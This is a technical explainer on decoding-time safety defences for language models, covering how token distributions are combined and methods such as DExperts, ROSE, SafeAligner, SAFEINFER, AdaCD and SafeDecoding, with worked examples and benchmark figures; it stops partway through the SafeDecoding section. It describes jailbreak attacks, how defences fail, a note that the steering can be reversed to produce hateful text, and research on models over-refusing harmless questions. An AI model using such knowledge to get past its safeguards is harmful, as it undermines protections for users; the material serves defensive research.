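# Combining several models' token distributions at decoding time to enforce safety

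## How several models' next-token distributions are combined

A large language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, a small program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but certain prompts, known as jailbreaks, can still get harmful answers. Later training can also unintentionally weaken a model's tendency to refuse. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu note in *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) that as few as 100 harmless training examples can cut refusals substantially.

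Decoding-time safety methods leave the trained model unchanged and alter how each next token is chosen. They also use either another language model's probabilities or the score of a classifier, a program that rates text as safe or unsafe. The main model is the capable model whose output needs to be safer; papers also call it the base, original, draft or target model. The safety model, also called the expert or anchor, is the one whose probabilities are trusted on safety. It is often much smaller than the main model and worse at most things other than refusing, which causes many problems.

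The approach is attractive mainly because it takes less computing power than retraining a large model. Retraining can also damage the model's other abilities. An operator can pair one small safety model with several main models and adjust the safety model's influence at any moment through a single number, the strength, usually written α.

### From logits to a written token

The pieces of text are tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read and write. Meta's Llama 2 has 32,000 of them, Llama 3 about 128,000. For every token x in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit z(x), which depends on all the text so far. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

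p(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y)), where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary.

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The full list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Since an exponential is never zero, no token has a probability of exactly zero, even if it would be an absurd continuation. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, because softmax exponentiates the logits, and most of the rules below rely on this.

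Decoding turns these distributions into text, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, survey dozens of ways to do it. Greedy search takes the most likely token every time. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so a token at 0.70 comes up in about seven of ten draws. Several adjustments are common. A temperature t divides every logit before the softmax, and t = 0.5 sharpens the three probabilities above to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. The tokens that remain after such a cut form the support of the distribution, and a token outside the support cannot appear.

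The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. An early token therefore affects the probabilities of all later tokens. For example, a response that opens with "Sure" usually continues very differently from one that opens with "Sorry".

### Five rules and one example

Statisticians devised some of the basic rules for combining distributions long before language models existed, to pool several experts' forecasts. Let p₁ and p₂ be the next-token distributions of two models given the same text, and let w₁ and w₂ be weights that add up to one.

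The mixture is a weighted average of the probabilities:

p(x) = w₁·p₁(x) + w₂·p₂(x).

The geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Written without logarithms, it is

p(x) = p₁(x)^w₁ · p₂(x)^w₂ / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the results add up to one. Dividing by Z is renormalisation. The pointwise minimum gives each token the lower of its two probabilities and then renormalises:

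p(x) = min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) / Z.

A contrast adds one model's logits and subtracts another's. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the general form is softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)), where z⁺ are the logits of a model with the wanted behaviour and z⁻ are those of a model to steer away from. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies p⁺(x) by (p⁺(x)/p⁻(x))^α. Some methods use three models. They subtract an anti-expert's logits from a safety model's and add the difference to the main model's logits. An anti-expert is a model tuned towards unwanted text.

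Reweighting by a classifier needs no second language model. The classifier estimates, for each candidate token, the probability v(x) that a response continuing with that token will end up safe. Researchers call this estimate a value. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the next token on the condition that the response turns out safe:

p(x | safe) = p(x)·v(x) / Z.

An early system of this type, FUDGE, used a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have a chosen attribute. The method works well only when that prediction is accurate, which it often isn't after only a few words.

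This example uses three tokens. Token A begins a compliant answer to a harmful request ("Sure", for instance), while B and C begin two differently worded refusals. Model 1 is a main model that has been jailbroken, and Model 2 is a safety model on which the same jailbreak failed. The classifier row uses assumed values of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.95 for A, B and C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
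| Model 1 alone | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| Model 2 alone | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.60 | C |
| Equal mixture | 0.355 | 0.295 | 0.350 | A |
| Equal geometric mixture | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | B |
| Minimum, renormalised | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.32 | B |
| Contrast, model 2 against model 1, α = 1 | 0.00003 | 0.17 | 0.83 | C |
| Model 1 reweighted by the classifier | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.33 | B |

The mixture barely helps. Model 2 gives A a probability of only 0.01, yet A keeps a probability of 0.355 in the mixture, and a greedy decoder still chooses it. Even if model 2 gave A a probability of zero, equal weighting would preserve half of model 1's 0.70. Unequal weights help only when they are extreme. Reducing A to 0.05 requires giving model 2 about 94 percent of the weight, which leaves the main model little influence. The geometric mixture needs only about 70 percent for the same reduction.

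*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a geometric mixture as giving each member a veto. A member that gives an outcome zero probability rules it out for the whole group, which it cannot do in an ordinary mixture. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a language model's veto is only partial unless top-k or similar truncation has already removed the token.

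*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains the difference intuitively. Drawing from a mixture is the same as choosing one of the models at random and drawing the token from it. Multiplying the distributions corresponds to having both models draw at once and keeping only the draws on which they agree. In the example, A would make up about 5 percent of those draws. The geometric mixture takes a square root of the product, which raises A's share to 14 percent. The same effect appears in a forecasting example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), where a monster is under one of three beds and two forecasters each nearly rule out a different bed. The ordinary average gives the third bed a probability of 49.98 percent, while the geometric average gives it about 94.6 percent, which is what most people would conclude from the two forecasts.

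*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places the mixture, the geometric mixture and the minimum on a single scale and explains their behaviour through KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x)·log(q(x)/p(x)) is zero when q and p are equal and grows very large if q gives high probability to something that p gives almost none. The geometric mixture is the distribution q that minimises the weighted sum of KL(q‖p₁) and KL(q‖p₂), so it avoids anything to which either model gives very low probability. The mixture instead minimises the weighted sum of KL(p₁‖q) and KL(p₂‖q), which heavily penalises giving very low probability to something that either model rates as likely. Anchored Decoding uses KL divergence to set an explicit budget for how far the output may move from a trusted model.

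Chan and colleagues also show that a mixture of models over whole responses can only achieve the average of its members' success rates. They prove this for correct answers, and the same algebra applies to harmful responses. If one model responds harmfully to 60 percent of a set of prompts and the other to 2 percent, an equal mixture responds harmfully to 31 percent.

A near-veto also has drawbacks. Under both the geometric mixture and the minimum, the likeliest token in the example is B, which is neither model's first choice. This is harmless here because B also opens a refusal, but in an ordinary answer the same effect can produce a bland or slightly wrong word that both models consider only acceptable. The minimum also depends heavily on Z. The three minimums add up to only 0.31, so dividing by that sum raises A from 0.01 to 0.03. The less two models overlap, the more renormalisation inflates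 the remaining probabilities. Consensus sampling, which compares the probabilities of whole responses, can return nothing when the overlap is too small.

The contrast has the strongest effect in the example, raising C well above the 0.60 that model 2 assigns it. But the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. A nonsense token with probability 0.001 in one model and 0.00001 in the other gains a factor of 100 at α = 1, so a contrast usually applies only to a shortlist of tokens that are already plausible under some model.

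When two models give identical distributions, the first four rules change nothing, so the rules' designers hope they will barely degrade responses to harmless requests. But models disagree for many reasons besides safety. A small safety model may give the correct next digit of a sum a low probability because it is bad at arithmetic, and the rule cannot distinguish this from a low probability given because a token is harmful.

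Combining distributions token by token also differs from combining the probabilities of whole responses. Chan and colleagues showed this with GPT-2, an old and small model, and two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two distributions should favour people who are both physicists and authors. Multiplying at each token gave too much probability to completions such as "a great guy", because "a" is an acceptable next word under either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of finished completions made names like Carl Sagan more likely. They then compared both sets of scores with those from a direct prompt for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.96 for the whole-text product and 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the token-level product. For safety, this means that two models can both assign high probability to every word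 of an answer's opening while favouring different answers. Most methods still work token by token because nobody can compute the exact whole-text combination over an endless set of possible texts.

### What the methods require

An operator needs to see the main model's probabilities at every step and be able to act on them before the next step begins. Many commercial services do not offer this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a test of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 model endpoints that responded, 164 (23 percent) returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google's Gemini returned log-probabilities at version 2.5 Pro but stopped from 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. In practice, the methods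 are available to companies that run their own models and to anyone using a model with downloadable weights.

The two models must usually share a vocabulary, because averaging p₁(x) and p₂(x) makes no sense if x is a whole word for one model and half a word for the other. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) allows the safety model to come from a different family than the main model, but the two must have the same token list. AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu) is designed to avoid this restriction by translating one model's tokens into the other's.

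A second model also takes up memory and adds computation. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) notes that in the usual way of combining distributions, every model makes a forward pass, one full computation through its network, for each token. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a main model with 13 billion parameters occupies about 26 gigabytes, and a safety model with 1.1 billion adds about 2, which is tolerable. A safety model as large as the main one doubles the memory needed, unless it differs from the main model only by a small set of added weights. A few methods avoid a second model by running the main one twice with opposite instructions, but this still requires extra computation.

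*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides defences into those that detect harmful material, such as filters, and those that change what the model writes, such as combining probabilities. A filter reads a finished prompt or response and either passes or blocks it. It needs no probabilities from the main model, so it works with any commercial service, but it cannot improve a bad answer, and it fails when its detection fails. In the paper's tests on Vicuna, an open chat model, a filter that looked for unnatural text in the prompt cut the success rate of an attack that adds gibberish from 100 percent to zero. Against another attack, which uses fluent prompts, the success rate stayed at 88 percent. A second filter, which asked the model to examine its own answers, flagged so many harmless ones on Llama 2 that the model's score on a general quality test fell from 6.38 to 1.31 out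 of 10. Combining probabilities can also fail, but its failures are usually partial, and an operator can use it together with filters.

### How experiments measure safety and cost

The main measure of safety is the attack success rate, the number of harmful responses divided by the number of attack prompts. A model that refused everything would have a perfect rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, includes questions that sound dangerous but are not.

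Utility scores measure how good the answers to ordinary requests remain. MT-Bench rates responses from 1 to 10 in eight areas, including writing, mathematics and coding. Just-Eval rates them from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and depth. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems. Chawla and colleagues check the final number in each answer, whereas Wang, Zhu and Cheng measure word overlap with a reference answer, so their GSM8K figures are not comparable.

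The time ratio measures speed by dividing the average time per generated token with the method by the average time without it. A ratio of 1.07 means each token takes 7 percent longer on average. Time is measured per token because refusals are short, so a method that refused more often would otherwise look faster. The ratio doesn't account for memory use or for training a safety model.

Deciding whether a response is harmful is the difficult part. One way is to search it for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and count every response without one as a successful attack. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) searches about 215,000 responses for 30 such phrases, instantly and at no cost. The alternative is a judge model, a language model or classifier that reads the response and rates its harm.

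The phrase count and the judge's score can differ widely. Xu, Jiang and colleagues reported both for several attacks on undefended Vicuna. Two attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time by phrase count, but the judge gave their responses average scores of 4.7 and 3.62 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. A third attack succeeded only 40 percent of the time by phrase count but still scored 3.63. The measures differ partly because a model can go off topic without refusing, which a phrase counter records as a successful attack.

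Chawla and colleagues identify further reasons why phrase matching and judges disagree. On HarmBench-Standard, a set of harmful requests, a list of 22 phrases counted 15.0 percent of their untuned Llama-3.1-8B's responses as refusals, while a judge found 49.1 percent harmless. Much of the gap was incoherent or repetitive text, which is useless to an attacker but contains none of the listed phrases. The list also misses polite refusals that use other wording. Conversely, it counts responses that apologise and then comply as refusals, and it may do the same with compliant answers that contain "illegal" or "harmful", since both words are on the list. On another set of harmful requests, with a different judge, phrase matching counted 30 percent of the same model's responses as refusals, but the judge rated only 11 percent safe. So no fixed correction would convert one measure into the other.

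A method can look better or worse depending on how refusals are counted. On XSTest, Wang, Zhu and Cheng found that SafeDecoding, which mixes in a safety-tuned copy of the main model, wrongly refused 28.4 percent of prompts according to a judge and 65.6 percent according to phrase matching. Without any defence, the figures were 20.0 and 26.8 percent. SafeDecoding therefore increased wrongful refusals by about 8 percentage points according to the judge and about 39 according to phrase matching.

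Judges are in principle the better measure because they read the whole response, but they often disagree with one another. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.23 among seven judges on the same responses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Judges that look for compliance with the request systematically disagreed with those that check the text against a list of forbidden categories.

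Judges look even less reliable when checked against human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human verdicts on responses to jailbreaks. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Their mistakes also inflated attack success. In one comparison, the attack that looked strongest became the weakest after a correction for false alarms. The test was hard because people labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy over all responses. Still, a difference of a few percentage points between two defences may come from the judge, particularly if one defence makes the model write in an unusual style. The study did not test judges on the output of defended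 models.

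## DExperts: subtracting the preferences of an unsafe model

Before chatbots were common, safety research on language models dealt mostly with toxicity. A model asked to continue an innocent sentence would sometimes produce insults or slurs. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) proposed correcting this while the model writes. They tuned one small model on toxic internet comments and another on inoffensive ones, then used the difference between the two to adjust a larger model. Several later defences against harmful requests reuse this subtraction.

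### The rule

All three models read the same text at each step. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the main model, the expert (the safety model) and the anti-expert, the next token comes from

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)).

Since adding logits multiplies probabilities, the rule is the same as

p̃(x) = p(x)·(p⁺(x)/p⁻(x))^α / Z.

If a token is twice as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert, its weight doubles at α = 1 and quadruples at α = 2. Liu and colleagues used α = 2 to reduce toxicity. A token that is equally likely under both models keeps its original weight.

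One of their examples is the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where "her" points towards violence and "his" probably doesn't. With assumed probabilities for three possible next words, one step at α = 2 looks like this:

| | her | his | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Expert | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Anti-expert | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Expert ÷ anti-expert | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
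| Ratio squared | 0.25 | 4.00 | 1.78 |
| Result, renormalised | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

The expert alone would still write "her" 30 percent of the time. The combination writes it only 7 percent of the time because it uses the ratio between the two tuned models' probabilities for the word, not how high either probability is.

Liu and colleagues first apply top-p sampling to the main model, with p = 0.9, and let the other two models adjust only the surviving tokens. This keeps out nonsense tokens with extreme ratios, but if every surviving token is harmful, the rule can only choose among harmful tokens.

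### The detoxification experiment

The main model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained the other two models, the expert and the anti-expert, on a public collection of comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The anti-expert trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators called toxic, and the expert trained on 1.4 million that no annotator called toxic. They built the pair in three sizes, and each model in the smallest pair had 124 million parameters.

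They then had each method generate 25 continuations, of up to 20 tokens each, for each of 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings. Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored the continuations. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. Diversity is the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

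| Method | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.45 | 0.85 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.58 | 0.86 | 25.39 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.61 | 0.86 | not reported |
| Further training on clean text | 36.0% | 31.21 | 0.84 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.83 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.02 | 0.73 | 0.248 |
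| DExperts, small pair | 11.8% | 38.20 | 0.83 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, large pair | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.84 | 0.334 |

PPLM adjusts the model's internal state with a classifier, and it is so slow that it was tested on only 1,000 prompts. GeDi reweights tokens by an estimate of whether they lead to toxic text. DExperts beat both by a wide margin. Its small pair of models did as well as the large pair on toxicity but produced less fluent text. DExperts took two to three and a half times as long per continuation as GPT-2 alone.

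Human raters found a smaller difference. They compared single continuations, most of which are harmless under any method, and judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percent more often than the reverse. They rated the two equally fluent.

Two further tests showed that DExperts can work with little training data and limited access to the base model. Three minutes of tuning on about 650 toxic comments brought toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level. The GPT-2 pair also worked on GPT-3 Ada, even though OpenAI's service, the only way to access that model, returned just the 100 most likely tokens. The share of openings with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5 to 11.1 percent. Liu and colleagues warned that the same technique could produce hateful text on purpose, since anyone who controls decoding can reverse the sign.

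These evaluations did not measure whether a model helps with a harmful request. Perspective scores text for abusive language, which polite instructions for making a nerve agent do not contain. A refusal that repeats the user's slur, however, may score as toxic. An insult can also appear anywhere in the text, but a model's compliance with a request usually shows in the first few tokens. The figures above are good evidence that the subtraction can steer a model, but weak evidence that it would stop a jailbreak.

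### From better prose to refusals

In 2023 Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding, which subtracts the log-probabilities of a weak "amateur" model from those of a strong one. They did this to improve the prose, because they expected faults such as repetition to be more pronounced in the amateur. To keep out nonsense, they considered only tokens whose probability under the strong model was at least a tenth of the top token's. Safety methods use a similar subtraction, but they subtract the preferences of an unsafe model instead of a weak one.

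Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, use a single model and run it twice. One run has a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that asks for safe and helpful answers, and the other has a "reverse" prompt that asks for the opposite. The rule is

softmax(z_safe − α·z_reverse), with α = 0.5 for written answers.

Unlike DExperts, this formula gives softmax((1 − α)z) when the two runs agree completely, which at α = 0.5 equals sampling at a temperature of 2. Greedy decoding, which Zhong and colleagues used, still picks the same token, but random sampling would produce much more random output. Above α = 1, the token ranking reverses wherever the runs agree, so the least likely token becomes the most likely. Zhong and colleagues did find that performance dropped at α = 1.1.

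ROSE improved safety scores by up to 14 points on Alpaca, an early open model with little safety training. The gains were modest on multiple-choice safety questions. On the CValues test, Alpaca-7B rose from 68.8 to 72.5 percent, while Qwen-chat-7B, which already had safety training, rose from 89.19 to 89.25 percent.

*Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps this formula but replaces the handwritten prompts with trained ones. Each trained prompt is a sequence of numerical vectors placed before the user's text. One prompt makes the model refuse harmful requests as often as possible, and the other makes it comply with everything. Training takes under three minutes per model and uses 200 questions.

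Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, ChatGPT rated 71.4 percent of responses harmless with an ordinary safety prompt, 84.4 percent with handwritten opposite prompts, and 92.4 percent with the trained pair. Under a role-play jailbreak, the share of Mistral-7B's responses that were harmless rose from 21 to 75 percent. Quality on ordinary tasks changed little on average, though one model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92 to 85 percent.

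Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAligner*, return to separate models. They tune a "sentinel" on safe answers to 628 harmful questions and an "intruder" on harmful answers to the same questions. Their rule subtracts probabilities where DExperts subtracts logits:

score(x) = (1 − α)·p(x) + α·(p_sentinel(x) − p_intruder(x)).

No token can gain or lose more than α from the second term, so exploding ratios are no longer a problem. But the published method then passes these scores through a softmax. The scores all lie between −1 and 1, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, even a score of 1 becomes a probability of about 0.002 percent. Greedy decoding still works because the softmax preserves the ranking, but plain random sampling would produce gibberish.

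GPT-4 rated responses to five jailbreaks from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). SafeAligner raised the average for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat from 1.83 to 4.24, while the best competing defence reached 3.21. It raised Phi-3-small from 3.15 to 4.82. Llama-3-8B already scored 4.37 and reached 4.92 with SafeAligner, but scored 5 with a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly. SafeAligner was weaker against encrypted requests on Qwen, scoring 2.96.

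Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SAFEINFER*, use a harm-tuned model without a matching safe one. They first add a vector, computed from examples of safe answers, to the main model's internal state. Then they apply

score(x) = p(x) − λ·max(p(x), p_harm(x))/Z, with λ = 0.99.

Suppose the main model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and "Sorry" 0.3, while the harm-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The larger probability for each token is 0.9 for "Sure" and 0.3 for "Sorry", or 0.75 and 0.25 after renormalisation. Subtracting 0.99 times these renormalised values from the main model's probabilities leaves about −0.04 for "Sure" and 0.05 for "Sorry", so the model refuses, even though "Sure" was originally more likely.

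Across six sets of harmful questions, the attack success rate on Llama-2 fell from 12.5–49.1 percent to 1.1–6.1 percent. The subtraction alone achieved most of this reduction, much more than the added vector alone. Mistral-7B remained far more vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 48.3 percent on one set. Over-refusal on XSTest barely changed for either model.

The evidence has two flaws. One of the six sets, HarmEval, also supplied the questions for tuning the harmful model, so its results probably overstate how well the method works. Banerjee and colleagues kept only HarmEval questions that Perspective scored as toxic, which leaves out the politely worded requests that a toxicity score misses.

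### Subtracting refusals instead

The same arithmetic can make a model less cautious. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that safety-trained models pay too much attention to words such as "kill", and that prompts stressing safety make this worse. The paper's method, SelfCD, compares a model's outputs with and without such a prompt and subtracts the difference, which is largely a tendency to refuse. The paper reported 20 percent fewer refusals on average with almost no loss of safety.

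Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, reran SelfCD on three newer models and got a worse result. Refusals of harmless questions fell by about 8 percentage points on average, but refusals of harmful ones also fell by about 6. Banerjee and colleagues, however, had tested SelfCD as a defence and found that it made Llama-2 safer, cutting attack success on one set from 20 to 3.3 percent. The two groups used different models and judges, and may have implemented the method differently.

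Qi and colleagues' own method, AdaCD, published in April 2026, decides at each token whether to add or subtract the refusal tendency. To find that tendency, it runs the model once normally and once under the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!". Each of the first ten tokens then goes through these steps:

1. Compute Δ = softmax(z_refuse − z_plain), which is concentrated on words such as "Sorry".
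2. Find the top token under the refusal prompt and its rank in the plain distribution. The agreement is 1 divided by that rank.
3. Add if the agreement is at least 0.9 and the plain run's top probability is at least 0.9 times the refusal run's. Otherwise subtract.
4. Choose the token with the highest p_refuse(x) ± 4.5·Δ(x), considering only tokens with at least 1 percent of the top token's plain probability.

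After the tenth token, the model continues with ordinary greedy decoding. A rank of 2 already gives an agreement of 0.5, so the first condition requires both runs to have the same top token. The idea is that a model refuses a truly harmful question firmly with or without the prompt, but refuses a harmless one less confidently.

For "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a question about a video game, Qwen3-8B's plain distribution gave 60.8 percent to "I", the start of an apology, and 0.87 percent to "Kill", the start of a real answer. Subtracting Δ raised "Kill" to 90.3 percent. Li and colleagues' original cutoff of a tenth would have excluded "Kill", so AdaCD uses a hundredth. Removing the cutoff produced garbage, such as "Airort delays K" in reply to a question about killing time at an airport.

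The main experiment used three sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous and three sets of harmful ones. A classifier, WildGuard, judged the responses. The figures are the average percentages of questions refused.

| Model | Harmless: no method | SelfCD | AdaCD | Harmful: no method | SelfCD | AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 32.57 | 19.94 | 16.62 | 99.28 | 91.51 | 99.10 |
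| Gemma2-9B | 41.21 | 36.45 | 32.98 | 99.71 | 94.54 | 99.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.77 | 8.67 | 7.89 | 99.44 | 93.38 | 99.68 |

AdaCD cut refusals of harmless questions by 10.35 points on average. Refusals of harmful questions rose by 0.13 points according to the abstract, or 0.07 going by the figures in the table, and both changes are too small to matter. Most of the benefit came from one set, OR-Bench, on which Llama3's refusals fell from 67.2 to 30.9 percent. Gemma2 still refused 62.6 percent of that set.

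The switch seems to help. When Δ was always subtracted, the three models refused 14.8 percent of harmless questions, compared with 19.2 percent under AdaCD, but they also refused fewer harmful questions, 97.5 percent compared with 99.6. Always adding Δ raised refusals of harmless questions to 48 percent. AdaCD slightly raised the score for general answer quality, from 4.43 to 4.49 out of 5, while SelfCD lowered it to 3.88. AdaCD's time ratio was only 1.02 to 1.05, compared with about 2 for SelfCD, because AdaCD's second run stops after ten tokens.

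The harmful questions were all plain requests, which these models already refused about 99 percent of the time. A jailbreak could be a serious problem for AdaCD. If it makes "Sure" the top token in the run without the refusal prompt, while the run with that prompt still produces "Sorry", the top tokens differ and the rule subtracts the refusal tendency, pushing the model further towards compliance.

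### What else the difference contains

All these methods rely on the two subtracted distributions differing mostly in safety, or mostly in refusal. But the rule also amplifies every other difference between them.

Liu and colleagues trained their expert on comments from the same source as the toxic ones so that the style of internet comments would cancel out. Without the expert, the main model's own logits take its place, and their difference from the anti-expert's logits includes that style. Perplexity then rose from 32 to 52 and diversity dropped, as the table above shows. In a companion experiment, they steered the emotional tone of text with models trained on film reviews. When used alone, these models tended to turn every text towards films.

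SafeAligner's pair has a more obvious mismatch. In the listed categories of its training data, safe answers average between 15 and 21 tokens and harmful ones between 184 and 272. The sentinel therefore learns to stop early as well as to refuse. Suppose that 20 tokens into a harmless answer, the sentinel gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.6 and the intruder gives it 0.01. At α = 0.5 that token gains 0.295, enough to outrank a next word that has a probability of 0.5 in the main model and equal probabilities in the other two, so the answer would end there. The pair also differs in writing style, because GPT-4 wrote the safe answers and a tuned Llama-3 wrote the harmful ones. Training the sentinel on safe answers as long as the harmful ones would show how much of the effect comes from length.

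Using one model under two prompts removes differences in training, but the prompts introduce other differences. ROSE's reverse prompt asks for an assistant that is unhelpful and dishonest as well as harmful, which may explain why ROSE also raised Alpaca's win rate on ordinary questions from 37.3 to 43.2 percent. That improvement is welcome, but it hardly suggests that the difference between the two output distributions reflects only safety.

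As a control, Zhong and colleagues replaced the reverse prompt with nonsense about a "pineapple-scented juggler". On CValues, the nonsense prompt produced about four fifths of the improvement that the real reverse prompt did. It produced no improvement on SafetyBench, a larger set of multiple-choice questions, so the prompt's meaning mattered there. In a similar comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that subtracting a run with no system prompt worked about as well as subtracting one with a handwritten harmful prompt, with 85.4 percent of responses harmless in the first case and 84.4 percent in the second.

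These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from amplifying the safety prompt, whatever the subtracted run contains. When Zhao and colleagues removed the safety prompt and subtracted their trained harmful prompt from an unprompted model, only 10 to 23 percent of responses were harmless on two models without safety training, presumably because both runs favoured compliance and so differed little. Subtracting the harmful prompt did help when the other run used the trained safety prompt. On one set of questions, this combination made 95 percent of responses from the weaker of these models harmless, compared with 68 percent when the subtracted run had no prompt.

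Competence is the hardest to separate out, since Li and colleagues designed contrastive decoding to amplify it. A safety model and an anti-expert of equal size and similar training should make similar mistakes, which mostly cancel in the subtraction. A small safety model's mistakes don't cancel this way when it is contrasted directly with a large main model.

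## SafeDecoding: mixing in a safety-tuned copy for the first tokens

SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues published in 2024, avoids much of this mismatch in competence because its safety model is a copy of the main model. About a minute of extra training makes the copy far more likely to refuse, without changing its vocabulary. The two models choose the first two tokens of a response together, and the main model writes the rest.

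SafeDecoding came from the observation that refusal tokens can still be among the most likely when a jailbreak succeeds. In one example, Vicuna-7B receives a harmful request followed by gibberish from the GCG attack. It gives "Sure" a probability of 85 percent, "I" 11 percent, "Sorry" 0.57 percent and "As" 0.20 percent. A greedy decoder picks "Sure" and the attack succeeds, even though the other three tokens often begin refusals, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

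Under attack, refusal tokens still rank high, so a rule that considers only a short list of top-ranked tokens can include them. This is more useful than the non-zero probability that Xu and colleagues stress, because a softmax gives every token a non-zero probability.

### Training the copy

The training data start with 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, such as theft, fraud and terrorism. The main model answers each request twice, with random sampling to vary the wording. GPT-4 then filters the answers to keep only explicit refusals, which leaves at most 72 examples. Xu and colleagues train the copy on these with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the copy needs little extra memory.

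The copy is trained on the main model's own refusals because training it on public safety datasets would change how it begins its responses. The two models' lists of likely tokens would then overlap less, and the tokens they still shared might not make grammatical sense. One of the test models, Dolphin, is "uncensored", meaning its developer tried to remove its refusals. To get any refusals from it, Xu and colleagues had to give it a system prompt telling it to reject every request.

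The copy is a poor assistant by itself. Its training examples include no harmless requests, and it learns to refuse those too. On Vicuna, the main model scores 6.70 on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, while the copy scores only 3.46. Some jailbreaks also still work on the copy. PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly in search of a version that works, succeeds 18 percent of the time.

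### Choosing a token

At each of the first two steps, both models compute their next-token distributions. SafeDecoding first selects the set of allowed tokens, called the support. It takes the k most likely tokens from each model and keeps those on both lists, using the smallest k that leaves at least c tokens.

Suppose a jailbroken main model gives "Sure", "I" and "Sorry" probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, while the safety model gives them 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. Let c be 3. At k = 1, the lists are "Sure" and "I", so they share no tokens. At k = 2, they share only "I". At k = 3, they share all three tokens, and the search stops.

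Each token in the support then gets the score

score(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x)),

where p is the main model's distribution and p′ the safety model's. At α = 0 the scores are the main model's probabilities, and at α = 1 they are the safety model's. Xu and colleagues use α = 3, which moves three times as far from the main model as the safety model does.

| | Sure | I | Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, p | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
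| Safety model, p′ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Difference, p′ − p | −0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Score at α = 3 | −1.30 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Negative scores set to zero, then renormalised | 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Softmax of the scores | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

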